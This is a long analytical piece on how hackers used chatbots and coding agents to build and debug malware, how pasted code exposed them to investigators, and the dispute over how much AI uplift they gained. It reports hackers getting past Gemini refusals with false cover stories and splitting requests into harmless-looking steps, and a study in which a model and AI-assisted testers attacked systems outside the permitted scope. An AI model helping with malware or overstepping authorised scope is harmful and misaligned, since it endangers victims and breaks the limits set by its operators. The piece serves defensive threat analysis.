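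ChatGPT refused to write a keylogger, which captures a password when the victim types it, but helped with a clipboard monitor, which captures one when the victim copies it. One possible reason is that clipboard managers are ordinary office software, so the request had a plausible lawful purpose. OpenAI similarly wrote that outputs such as clipboard monitoring and simple upload scripts were "not inherently malicious".

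That defence is weaker for some of the other code. According to OpenAI, the developer also used ChatGPT to produce and refine "working code" for replacing the contents of a clipboard, and for getting past the warnings that Windows shows before it runs an unfamiliar program. Criminals replace clipboard contents to swap a victim's cryptocurrency address for their own. Lawful uses are possible for both, such as security testing, but are much rarer than for a clipboard manager. OpenAI did not publish the requests, so outsiders cannot tell how obvious their purpose was.

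Requesting components separately also created work. The resulting pieces seldom fit together at the first attempt, and someone who cannot describe the whole program to the model has to find out why. This probably explains some of the debugging, which continued over many conversations. The developer kept using a few accounts and returned to the same code, whereas the ScopeCreep developer had abandoned each account after one improvement. Keeping the accounts must have been more convenient, but it left investigators a longer history to read.

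Many of the prompts in OpenAI's case study required deep knowledge of Windows, which suggests a more capable user than the reference to "vibe-coding" in its heading implies. Vibe-coding means letting a model write software while paying little attention to the code. Other prompts were for simple chores, such as generating passwords in bulk and automating job applications, though OpenAI did not explain the job applications.

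### Korean-language accounts with one job each

Each of the Korean-language accounts appeared to specialize in one kind of task, such as converting browser extensions from Chrome to Safari, configuring private network connections on Windows servers, or developing extensions for the Mac's file manager. Many accounts were active in the same narrow periods. OpenAI called these workflows structured, and they look more like the work of a team than of one person.

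Much of the work resembled ordinary software development, and the users had ChatGPT write a sample privacy policy for Apple's App Store. But they also explored ways to run an implant in memory and to intercept calls that programs make to Windows, and they generated, modified and debugged scripts for extracting browser passwords. Some accounts drafted phishing emails in Korean, often about cryptocurrency.

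OpenAI compared this activity with a campaign that Trellix had described in August in *The Coordinated Embassy Hunt*. Between March and July 2025, the attackers sent at least 19 phishing emails to embassies and foreign ministries, often posing as diplomats. The emails led to a version of XenoRAT, a remote-access trojan. The attackers kept instructions and stolen data in private GitHub repositories, so infected machines appeared to be contacting a site that many programmers use every day.

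The two sets of activity shared several features. The ChatGPT users wrote in Korean, experimented with retrieving files from GitHub and handling its access tokens, and worked at hours consistent with Chinese and Korean time zones. Trellix had found that 62% of the attackers' activity carried the Chinese time zone and 35.5% the Korean one.

None of this identifies the ChatGPT users. Huge numbers of programmers use GitHub, and the time zones cover a large part of East Asia. Some details also count against a link, since Trellix described diplomatic invitations and Windows malware, while the ChatGPT accounts produced cryptocurrency lures and Mac software. If the same organisation was behind both, these may have been different projects.

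Trellix attributed the campaign to Kimsuky, a North Korean group that Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, because the servers and methods matched the group's earlier operations. But the attackers stopped work completely during Chinese holidays, including a three-day festival in April, and not during Korean ones. Trellix therefore had medium confidence that the attackers were working from China or were culturally Chinese.

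Trellix did not mention AI, and OpenAI found no evidence that its models had generated the malware in the embassy campaign. The comparison supports OpenAI's decision to treat the accounts as suspicious, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT repaired XenoRAT.

### Chinese-language accounts and GOVERSHELL

The evidence is better for the Chinese-language accounts because two security companies had studied malware that resembled the code the accounts' users were working on. OpenAI matched the accounts to a group that Volexity calls UTA0388 and Proofpoint calls UNK_DROPPITCH.

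OpenAI described the users as technically competent but unsophisticated. They discussed details of AES, a standard encryption method, but protected their traffic with a simple, fixed key. They asked ChatGPT to draft or repair client and server programs in the Go programming language, including code to encrypt messages, report details of an infected computer and send it commands. In some tests they turned off the checks that confirm a server's identity, as many web developers do when an encrypted connection fails.

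OpenAI thought the users had mainly gained speed and better language. They could write phishing emails with fewer errors, produce routine code faster and make "quicker adjustments when something failed", which amounts to debugging.

Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* had already described the group's malware in July. It covers phishing emails that UNK_DROPPITCH sent in April and May 2025 to people at large investment banks who analysed Taiwan's semiconductor industry. The sender claimed to represent a fictitious investment firm. A link in one email led to HealthKick, a simple backdoor that ran commands and returned the results.

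Proofpoint's analysts found faults of the kind a programmer might ask a chatbot to fix. HealthKick expected the same header twice in every message, and the analysts could not tell whether this was deliberate. A second program, delivered in late May, treated the server's greeting as a command. The server's regular check-in messages interfered with the operators' commands and caused errors. The operators also made typing mistakes, which suggested that they were entering the commands by hand.

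OpenAI lists a structured message format among the things the users worked on with ChatGPT. Such a format would have prevented the mix-up between check-ins and commands, but nothing connects that request to this fault, and Proofpoint did not mention AI.

### Checking the match against Volexity's findings

Volexity published its own report, *APT Meets GPT*, on 8 October 2025, and described UTA0388 as "appearing to use LLMs to assist their ops". Volexity had been detecting the group's phishing emails since June. The emails delivered GOVERSHELL, a Go backdoor that Volexity regarded as the successor to HealthKick.

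The Hacker News (2025) listed the five variants Volexity had identified, counting HealthKick as the first. *Attacking Asia with AI*, a summary by the Taiwanese security company CyCraft, explains how each one communicated with its server. The last column of the table gives the closest request that OpenAI described.

| Variant | First seen | How it communicated | Similar work with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
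| HealthKick | April 2025 | Imitation of encrypted web traffic, with simple scrambling | None described |
| TE32 | June 2025 | The same imitation, with AES encryption | Encrypting messages with AES |
| TE64 | Early July 2025 | Encrypted web requests with regular structured reports | Moving to encrypted web requests; structured messages |
| WebSocket | Mid-July 2025 | A lasting two-way connection with AES encryption | Building such a connection and securing it |
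| Beacon | September 2025 | Encrypted web requests at random intervals | Checking in with a server at intervals |

The developers rebuilt the communication code repeatedly over five months, and most of their ChatGPT requests were about it. The WebSocket variant contained an update command that did nothing, so the group was apparently using unfinished malware.

The resemblance is suggestive, but all these features are common in remote-control software. OpenAI also did not date the requests, so readers cannot tell whether the users asked for a feature before it appeared in GOVERSHELL or were fixing it afterwards. OpenAI had better evidence because it could compare "implementation details" in the users' code with published descriptions of the malware, but it did not publish those details.

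The strongest of the other links between the accounts and the group is an email address used for both a ChatGPT account and phishing messages. The choice of targets is weaker evidence, because Proofpoint had found three Chinese state-sponsored groups pursuing Taiwan's semiconductor industry in the same few months. OpenAI's report cites Volexity's, so the two companies had probably shared information, and their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would be.

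This evidence makes it likely that people in or close to UTA0388 brought code related to GOVERSHELL to ChatGPT. OpenAI was slightly more cautious, saying the overlap suggested that they had used its models "to try to support their primary malware development". The evidence does not show which parts ChatGPT wrote or repaired, whether any of that code reached a victim, or how long the work would have taken without ChatGPT.

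Volexity found most of its signs of AI use in the phishing. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* reports that one email mixed English, Mandarin and German. Some of the malware archives contained pornographic videos or Buddhist chants for no apparent reason. Volexity concluded that no single item proved the hackers had used a language model, but that the evidence as a whole strongly supported it.

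According to The Hacker News, Volexity had medium confidence that the group used automation, "LLM or otherwise", to create and send some messages with almost no human oversight. This judgement covers the emails and the files sent with them. The group also sent emails in French and German, languages OpenAI did not mention, so it may have used another model or ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI missed. Volexity lacked the data to say whether the group's use of AI had succeeded.

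CyCraft also argued that the malware's switch from C++ to Go, and the group's tendency to rewrite code instead of improving it, were characteristic of AI-generated software. Human programmers switch languages and rewrite code too, especially when they inherit a program with as many faults as HealthKick's successor had. Frequent rewriting would also mean the group used ChatGPT less for repair than OpenAI's description suggests.

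### TEMP.Zagros and its server address

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described a case in which asking for help clearly harmed the hackers. They belonged to TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group better known as MuddyWater. The group had relied on publicly available tools but was now developing its own, including a C2 server written in Python. Google called this an evolution in the group's capability.

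After Gemini refused some of its requests, TEMP.Zagros gave false, innocent-sounding reasons for what it wanted, as did some other actors in the report. Google responded by strengthening its classifiers and training the model to refuse similar requests. Linder and colleagues propose judging requests by their technical content, which would make such cover stories less useful.

The group also gave Gemini a script and asked for help with it. The script waited for encrypted messages, decrypted them, and carried out commands to transfer files or control a computer remotely. Its code included the encryption key and the domain name of the group's C2 server.

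Security teams can use the domain name to block connections to the server and search their records for machines that have already contacted it. If someone has recorded the traffic, the key may also let investigators read the commands and stolen files in it. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that the information had helped it disrupt the wider campaign and had shown how the attackers' capabilities were changing.

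Google did not say whether Gemini fixed the script, whether the server was already controlling victims' machines, or what the disruption involved. It also did not say whether the script led it to TEMP.Zagros or whether it was already watching the account.

In the same report, Google says that the Chinese state-backed group APT41 also asked Gemini for help with its own tools in August 2025. The group wanted technical support with C++ and Go code, including a C2 framework it called OSSTUN, and help obfuscating code. Google learned the framework's name but did not report that the requests revealed any servers.

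### How repair requests expose their authors

Google concluded from the TEMP.Zagros case that hackers' reliance on language models had sometimes caused "critical operational security failures". It gave only this example, but OpenAI's earlier cases support the conclusion. STORM-0817's code showed what its unfinished spyware would collect, a user linked to North Korea revealed where undetected programs were stored, and the ScopeCreep developer's crash reports identified C2 servers.

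The argument is strongest for debugging, as the ScopeCreep crash reports had already suggested. When a program fails to connect to its server, the code that makes the connection is likely to contain the address and the key, whereas a new program needs only a placeholder. Hackers also have reason to share the latest version, since it is the most useful for finding the fault, so an investigator may see the malware as it is that day.

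Code can identify its author even if it contains no secrets. OpenAI connected the Chinese-language users to GOVERSHELL through details of their programming. Programming habits are hard to change quickly, unlike a server address.

Security companies can often get the same information from malware that has reached a victim. Proofpoint published HealthKick's server addresses and fixed key after studying files from phishing emails, without any help from an AI developer. A script pasted into an AI model mainly gives defenders the information earlier, as it did in the STORM-0817 case. It can also reveal the server's code, which antivirus companies seldom see because it never runs on a victim's machine.

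None of this is a reason for a model to answer the request, because the developer has the evidence once the user sends the code, even if the model refuses. Helping hackers so that they come back with the next fault and reveal more would mean improving malware in the hope that someone notices it in time. TEMP.Zagros pasted its script even though Gemini had refused some of its other requests, which suggests that refusals do not always drive such users away.

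Repeated requests should make exposure more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each debugging session has a 1% chance of bringing an account to an investigator's attention. If the sessions were independent, the chance would be about 18% after 20 sessions and about 63% after 100. But a monitoring system that misses a program once will probably miss it again, so the true figure after 100 sessions could be much lower.

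### When exposure does not happen or does little harm

An AI developer can learn from pasted code only if the code passes through a service it monitors. It doesn't see the code of hackers who run a model on their own machines. Investigators also have less to review when the developer has agreed not to keep a business customer's data.

Hackers may use someone else's account even on a monitored service. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Fancy Bear, the Russian military group, used the PROMPTSTEAL malware against Ukraine. The program queried an openly available Chinese model for commands to run on the victim's computer. It reached the model through the online platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens. If so, tracing the tokens would have led investigators to another victim. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program designed to have Gemini rewrite its code, also contained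 an access key, and Google disabled the assets connected with the program.

Hackers can also spread their requests across several companies. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes a program that queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action. A developer could split debugging in the same way so that each company saw only part of the code, although this program does not use the models to repair its own code.

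The evidence also has to reach a person who understands it. Defenders can't use a C2 address in a conversation that nobody reviews. If finding the account takes months, the hackers may have moved to another server by then. In the embassy campaign that Trellix described, the attackers sometimes made several changes in an hour to the file that infected machines would download.

TEMP.Zagros carelessly broke a basic programming rule, which is to keep passwords and keys out of code. Hackers who follow this rule reveal much less when they share code with a chatbot, so the public cases probably overrepresent those who don't.

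Exposure may also do less damage to groups that can rebuild quickly. Lawfare makes this argument about SilkParasite, an espionage group whose malware the security company Bitdefender exposed. SilkParasite was using AI to develop more families of malware, so Lawfare thought it would recover relatively quickly from losing one, which would once have set it back significantly.

Coding agents have since created another way for hackers to expose themselves, one that does not depend on the AI developer. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed prompt logs that Cisco's security research group, Talos, had collected from attackers' own computers, which ran tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

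## How much the help added: the dispute over uplift

Hackers kept pasting their code into chatbots that other people could monitor, so they presumably found the help useful. By the end of 2025, AI companies and security researchers had reached different conclusions about how useful it was. OpenAI and Google found that hackers worked more efficiently but gained no new capabilities. Anthropic found that people without much skill were selling working malware. Several outside researchers doubted that company reports could prove how much the AI models had helped.

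Some of the disagreement comes from the word "uplift", which researchers use in two ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers ask whether AI makes people more able to cause harm, while researchers who study human performance count any measurable gain in output. A hacker who uses AI to fix a crash two days sooner has received uplift in the second sense, but perhaps not in the first.

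### What each side could point to

OpenAI and Google could cite the malware itself in support of their position. OpenAI had called STORM-0817's surveillance functions standard and the ScopeCreep malware "not particularly novel". Defenders can keep using existing methods against familiar malware, even if hackers produce it somewhat faster.

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017 and now works for the security company Expel, takes this argument further. *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) quotes him as saying that with malware "volume has never been the issue". Criminals were already infecting hundreds of thousands or even millions of machines before generative AI existed, so producing malware faster does not remove what was holding them back.

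Google's own position was shifting by November 2025, when it wrote that attackers were moving beyond the 2024 baseline of "using AI tools for technical support", as CIO Dive reported. It had found malware that queried a model while running, though it called some of the new techniques experimental. Security professionals disagreed about how much this mattered. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout told Assured Intelligence (2025) that it was the first evidence of AI operating inside an attack, while Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, thought the discoveries "pretty minor".

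In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that people with few technical skills had used AI for work, such as developing ransomware, that "would previously have required years of training". Its main example was GTG-5004, the British ransomware seller. Anthropic's argument does not depend on the malware being new. Ordinary ransomware can still lock a hospital's files, and if the seller could not have built it without AI, criminals have one more supplier.

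The North Korean workers in the same report are a better test of whether people who depend on a model can produce working software, because their employers could judge the results. Anthropic thought they could not write basic code without Claude, yet they passed technical interviews and, according to public reporting, kept jobs at Fortune 500 companies. About 80% of their Claude use was consistent with active employment. But 61% of it concerned the visible parts of websites, for which models have plenty of public examples to learn from. Their success is therefore little evidence that people like them could use a model to write code that gets past antivirus software.

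The outside critics were mostly reacting to Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, a suspected Chinese state group. Anthropic claimed that Claude Code had carried out 80 to 90% of the group's intrusion work against about 30 targets. Daniel Card, a cybersecurity researcher, called this "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then at Meta, had accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. Meta also had an interest in the matter, because it published such models.

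Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told CyberScoop that the techniques in the report were "all off-the-shelf things" and that it contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other defenders look for the same attack in their own records. Without such traces, outsiders cannot confirm that an attack happened as described, let alone work out how much AI contributed.

His objection applies only partly to GTG-5004. Anthropic published the seller's web address, contact details and some advertisements, so outsiders could confirm that the seller existed and see what was for sale. They could not check whether Claude had written the code or whether the seller needed its help. OpenAI's finding that hackers gained no novel capability is equally hard to check, because it relies on prompts and code that OpenAI did not publish.

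### A toy calculation: faster work and finished work

How much time a model saves depends partly on how much of the work is debugging. Suppose a skilled developer needs 100 hours to build a piece of malware and spends half of them debugging. If a model makes debugging four times faster, the debugging takes 12.5 hours instead of 50, and the whole job takes 62.5 hours instead of 100, which is 1.6 times faster. Even if the model fixed every fault instantly, the job would be only twice as fast.

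By Amdahl's law, if debugging takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. The result varies a lot with *p*.

| Share of time spent debugging | Whole job, if debugging is four times faster | Upper limit, if debugging takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.18 times faster | 1.25 times faster |
| 50% | 1.6 times faster | 2 times faster |
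| 80% | 2.5 times faster | 5 times faster |

The threat reports do not give this share for any real hacker or measure how much faster the debugging became. Asking the hackers would not settle it. Hughes and colleagues cite a study from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI tools to speed them up but took 19% longer with them. The tools have improved greatly since, but people may still be poor judges of the time they save.

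The calculation does not apply to someone who could not have finished without the model, because there is no original number of hours to divide. The comparison has to be between the chances of finishing with and without the model. Suppose a program has ten faults, and any one left unfixed will end the project. A beginner with a 70% chance of fixing each fault has about a 3% chance of finishing. If a model raises the chance for each fault to 95%, the chance of finishing rises to about 60%. For an expert whose chance for each fault rises from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of finishing rises only from 90% to 99%.

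The beginner becomes about 21 times as likely to finish, even though none of the fixes would impress an expert. OpenAI could therefore be right that its model did nothing new, and Anthropic could also be right that someone had built a program they couldn't have built before. The example overstates the model's help by assuming that the faults are independent. If the model cannot fix one kind of fault, it will probably fail on similar ones, and the beginner will still be stuck.

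Speed can also decide whether an attack happens at all. A developer who needs three weeks to build a tool for exploiting a software flaw will be too late if the victim fixes the flaw in two. Working 1.6 times faster, the developer would finish in about 13 days, one day before the fix. Speed also matters when antivirus companies have begun to detect a piece of malware and its developer has to change it. By 2026 a Russian espionage group had automated that work, according to Anthropic. Hutchins thinks such changes help attackers less than people fear, because modern security software checks what a program does more than what its code looks like.

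### Was the same help available elsewhere?

OpenAI's 2024 reports compared its models with public tools that do not use AI, a standard that suits general questions better than debugging. Anyone can learn how to encrypt a file from public code or a programming forum, but a model can also read the user's own program and error message and suggest which line is wrong.

People could get personal help before chatbots, though. Hughes and colleagues describe how sellers of hard-to-use criminal tools also sold help with setting them up, and later sold whole services instead. Someone who bought a ransomware kit could therefore ask the seller for help when it failed. STORM-0817 was writing its own spyware, so it had no seller to ask. It may have had colleagues who could find the fault, in which case ChatGPT mainly saved them time.

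Sources of help that are all "available" can also differ in price, speed and privacy. A hacker who posts broken malware on a public forum may wait days for an answer and exposes the code to rivals, security researchers and possibly the police. A hired programmer might steal the code. A chatbot answers in seconds and costs little, though its developer may be monitoring the conversation.

Comparing a model with rival chatbots is a poor test of how much it helped a hacker. If ten models can all fix the same bug, each company can truthfully say that the hacker would have got the answer elsewhere, even though the ten models together have changed what hackers can do.

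The availability of other ransomware matters most for estimating the harm to victims. GTG-5004 may have gained a great deal from Claude, but other criminals were already selling ransomware. If GTG-5004's customers would otherwise have bought a similar product, the number of attacks may hardly have changed. It would have risen if the low price or GTG-5004's advertising attracted people who would not otherwise have bought ransomware. Anthropic identified no buyers, so nobody outside the company can tell which happened.

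### Would an open-weight model have done as well?

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can run the models privately. Refusals and account bans would have done little to hinder hackers if such a model could have fixed the same bugs.

In 2024 and 2025, offline models were usually worse than mainstream chatbots. Members of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied found it increasingly hard to get round the chatbots' safeguards after late 2024, and began sharing methods for using offline models instead. The researchers describe those models as slower, demanding to run and generally of far lower quality. Products sold as criminal AI were no better. The apparent developers of one admitted that it was just an "unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get similar results from GPT-J 6B, the free model it ran on.

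The gap had narrowed by late 2026. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for an experiment with penetration testers, partly because it did well on a cybersecurity benchmark and partly because it seldom interrupted authorised work for safety reasons. DeepSeek usually publishes its models' weights. The testers who used the model did far better than those without one, so a hacker could probably now use a model of this kind to fix most ordinary faults.

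That does not mean the hackers of 2024 could have done the same. Even now, hackers who switch to private models to avoid monitoring may have to give up the most capable ones. Yu and colleagues did not compare DeepSeek's model with a closed one, and I know of no reason to assume the two would be equally good at finding an obscure fault.

### What company reports cannot show

The threat reports cover only the hackers that companies caught, so they probably overstate how much hackers depend on AI. A beginner who asks for help with every step leaves far more evidence than an expert who asks about one certificate error, so companies probably catch a larger share of the hackers who rely heavily on the model.

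Companies also choose which cases to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic warned that its case studies "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. Guru and colleagues analysed Anthropic's larger collection of banned accounts, which included only those with enough detail to classify. About two-thirds of these accounts had used Claude to develop malware, but nobody can estimate the share among hackers in general without knowing how many accounts Anthropic missed or left out.

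The same problem affects trends. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The score includes potential harm as well as harm that occurred, and it does not measure what people did with Claude against what they could have done without it.

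Anthropic's September 2026 report defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than without it, taking into account the speed, scale and depth of their operations. But a case study describes only what happened with AI. Investigators have to guess what would have happened without it from the questions a user asked. Outsiders cannot do the same because the companies have published descriptions and simulated prompts instead of full conversations.

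Everyone involved in the dispute has an interest in the answer. OpenAI and Google benefit if their products seem to add little to crime. Anthropic benefits if it seems vigilant and its models seem powerful, although admitting that Claude wrote ransomware for a criminal is also bad publicity. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. Hutchins's employer sells threat detection, so his view that well-defended organisations can cope suits its business.

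Outside research can be unreliable too. A paper from a prominent institution described WannaCry as AI-powered, although the attack took place five years before ChatGPT was released. Hutchins helped to expose the paper and the institution withdrew it, but executives had already used it to justify spending on security.

Some researchers use estimates where measurements are missing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much AI increased the expected harm in various attack scenarios, using judgments from human experts and from language models playing the part of experts. The estimated harm rose in nearly all the scenarios, with the largest increase in a phishing scenario. There was no clear sign that the increase depended strongly on the attacker's capability. These estimates are informed guesses, useful mainly for showing what still needs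 to be measured.

### Controlled studies of people using AI

The best way to measure uplift is to give some people AI, withhold it from others and compare the results. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, done for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking exercises, half of them with models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

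Few differences were large enough to rule out chance. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. The novices' gain would matter if it is real, but gains of that size are hard to confirm in small groups. If each group had 40 people and about half succeeded, for example, a difference would have to reach roughly 22 points to be statistically significant by the usual test.

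Among participants who finished an exercise, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped weaker novices finish, the novices who finished with AI differed in skill from those who finished without it.

Most of the novices' gain came on the first questions of an exercise. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started. Refusals hindered some participants. Half of those with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up requests.

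The results soon looked dated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, while human participants with a chatbot had failed the harder exercises after as long as eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that required no hacking knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

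One model used progress that another model had left on a target, so some of the attempts may have been easier than they should have been. The exercises also had no defenders. Still, by April 2026 it was no longer safe to conclude that AI offered little help to novices, at least for tasks like these.

AISI's own tests point to the same rapid change. AISI measures cybersecurity tasks by how long they take human experts, and estimates the length of task that models can complete by themselves. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, at an 80% success rate. That is almost a sixfold increase each year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than a threefold increase each year. An assessment of uplift from 2024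 can therefore be accurate for its time but a bad guide to 2026.

UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two longer attacks, one of 32 steps on a simulated corporate network and one of 7 steps on an industrial control system. Performance kept improving as the models used more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails on a low budget may therefore succeed for a hacker who can pay for more computing power.

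TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* describes an assessment that found AI could help at many stages of an attack, including writing malicious code, but that agents lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. A person who can spot such errors may get much more from the same model.

### Experienced testers and self-tests

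The study by Yu and colleagues suggests that this was still true in late 2026. They recruited 40 people, paired them mainly by penetration testing experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair access to Claude Code running DeepSeek's model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network. The researchers also ran the model on its own.

| | People with AI | People without AI | AI alone |
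|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Found weaknesses in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Attacked systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

AI helped most people but did not raise the best performance. The person with AI outscored the other in 18 of the 20 pairs, yet the highest score was 158 without AI and 135 with it. The time limit also makes it hard to tell whether AI made people faster or let them do things they otherwise couldn't, since some of those who never reached the internal network might have done so with a second day.

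Testers using AI intervened 1,131 times. They told the model what to do next in nearly half of these interventions and pointed out an error in only 40. They seem to have contributed more by choosing a direction than by correcting mistakes, although they may have missed some mistakes.

Hutchins found AI less useful to attackers when he tried to produce malware with it, acting in turn as a novice, a moderately skilled hacker and an expert. As a novice he mostly got programs that did not work. As a moderately skilled hacker he got common techniques that antivirus software would probably catch, and as an expert he worked a little faster. These results fit the early forum evidence, but they come from one person's informal test, and an expert may not behave as a real novice would. Malware also has to keep running on a defended computer, which the exercises Claude Code solved did not require.

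*Script Kiddie Uplift* tested ten models from mid-2025 on eight tasks a novice might attempt, each divided into harmless-looking steps. The models rarely refused when asked for one step at a time. This suggests that refusals would not have held back many patient beginners, but it does not show that they could have assembled the results.

None of these studies measured how much AI helps people repair malware. Researchers could approximate this without using malware by asking programmers to fix a harmless remote-support tool with faults in its networking and encryption. Half could use a model, and the other half could use search engines and forums. Recording who finished and how long they took would show whether the model helped more people fix the tool and whether it helped them work faster.

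### What criminals say to one another

Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 forum threads related to AI, posted between November 2022 and December 2025, and read 3,203 of them closely. They found no credible account of a model meaningfully improving a malicious payload or making a remote-access trojan harder to detect. One forum member warned that beginners would not know which part of their code had broken or how to ask for a fix.

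The researchers then extended the study to July 2026. From January, forum members widely adopted Claude, mostly for general programming. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results. Some members announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it.

Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had greatly improved criminals' tools, people would be selling the results or the methods on the forums. The argument is fairly persuasive for beginners, who tend to learn and shop there. It is weaker for state groups and closed criminal gangs, which have no reason to advertise a method that works. GTG-5004 did advertise on criminal forums, but one seller can succeed while most beginners fail. A company looking for serious misuse is also much more likely to investigate that seller than the beginners.

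## 2026: automated rework of detected malware, and the developers' countermeasures

In 2026, members of criminal forums complained that AI gave them little of use, but some state hackers were using it regularly. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a Chinese group, UNC795, that used Gemini several days a week to troubleshoot code, do research and develop tools for its intrusions.

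UNC795's activity triggered Gemini's safety systems, and Gemini did not comply with the group's attempts to create things that Google's policies forbid. Google did not say whether Gemini also declined to help with troubleshooting. The group kept using Gemini, so it probably got some useful help.

Google saw similar requests from two groups it had written about before. Hackers who were probably part of APT41, another Chinese group, asked Gemini to troubleshoot and to translate code into other programming languages. They also pasted in documentation for open-source tools and asked how to use the tools. The Iranian group APT42, whose earlier requests had mostly been about phishing, was now developing new malware and using Gemini to debug it.

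Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. It had found more links than before between what hackers asked Gemini and what they did to victims, but still no "breakthrough capabilities". In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that hackers most often used language models for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else did. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported that by September the group's chief analyst, John Hultquist, thought it safe to assume that every threat actor was using AI in some way.

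OpenAI's 2026 threat reports add little about malware. Its February report is about scams, propaganda and attempts to gather information about Americans. Its June report and its August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), cover influence operations. This focus on other topics may only reflect which cases the company chose to publish. The year's most detailed malware cases come from Google and Anthropic.

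### From pasted code to unattended repair

In most of the cases up to 2025, the hacker noticed a fault, pasted the code into a chatbot, copied the correction back and ran the program to see whether it worked. A coding agent, a tool that ordinary programmers also use, can do all of this by itself. It runs the program, reads the error message and edits the file, repeating these steps until the program passes a test set by the user.

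PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, was an early attempt to rework malware without a person. The malware was designed to request new code for itself from Gemini while running, so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google Threat Intelligence Group regarded it as experimental. Its developer had disabled the part that would have replaced the program with a new version, and the malware could not yet break into a victim's device. Google also did not describe any step for checking whether a new version worked or escaped detection, and without one, a program that keeps rewriting itself may well stop working.

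HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025, also contacted Gemini while running. Google's February report says it requested code to download and run a second piece of malware, and did not rewrite itself. The May report instead says it requested ways to disguise its own code. The February account is probably more reliable because it draws on a detailed examination of samples, while the May description sounds more like PROMPTFLUX. Google noted that HONESTCUE's request would not look malicious to anyone who did not know malware had sent it.

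One person or small group seems to have written HONESTCUE. A single user submitted the samples, each slightly different from the last, to VirusTotal, possibly to find out which antivirus products would catch them. If so, the developer was still testing by hand.

Other hackers used AI to disguise malware before releasing it. Google's May report describes two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that hackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. A language model had padded both with harmless, useless code. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. In CANFAIL, the model had left comments explaining which blocks of code were unused.

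By the second quarter of 2026, agents were repairing their own work during a real attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group published the case on 8 September. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that the attackers broke into an organisation's cloud account, then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions to plan, build and run a campaign to collect passwords and keys in less than six hours. According to CyberInsider, the agents fixed errors as they occurred and obtained thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

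These errors were presumably in scanning tools and scripts, not in an implant on a victim's computer. Even so, nobody had to slow the campaign down by pasting them into a chatbot.

Some hackers still worked in the older way. The September report also describes a China-linked group that asked several models to write attack scripts and phishing messages and to debug errors. Another Chinese group tried to design an agent that would explore a target's network by itself, but Google saw no sign that the attempt succeeded.

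### GTG-20006 and the automated rebuild

The clearest case of unattended malware repair comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report. It involved Russian-speaking hackers, labelled GTG-20006 by Anthropic, whose activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were especially interested in military drones.

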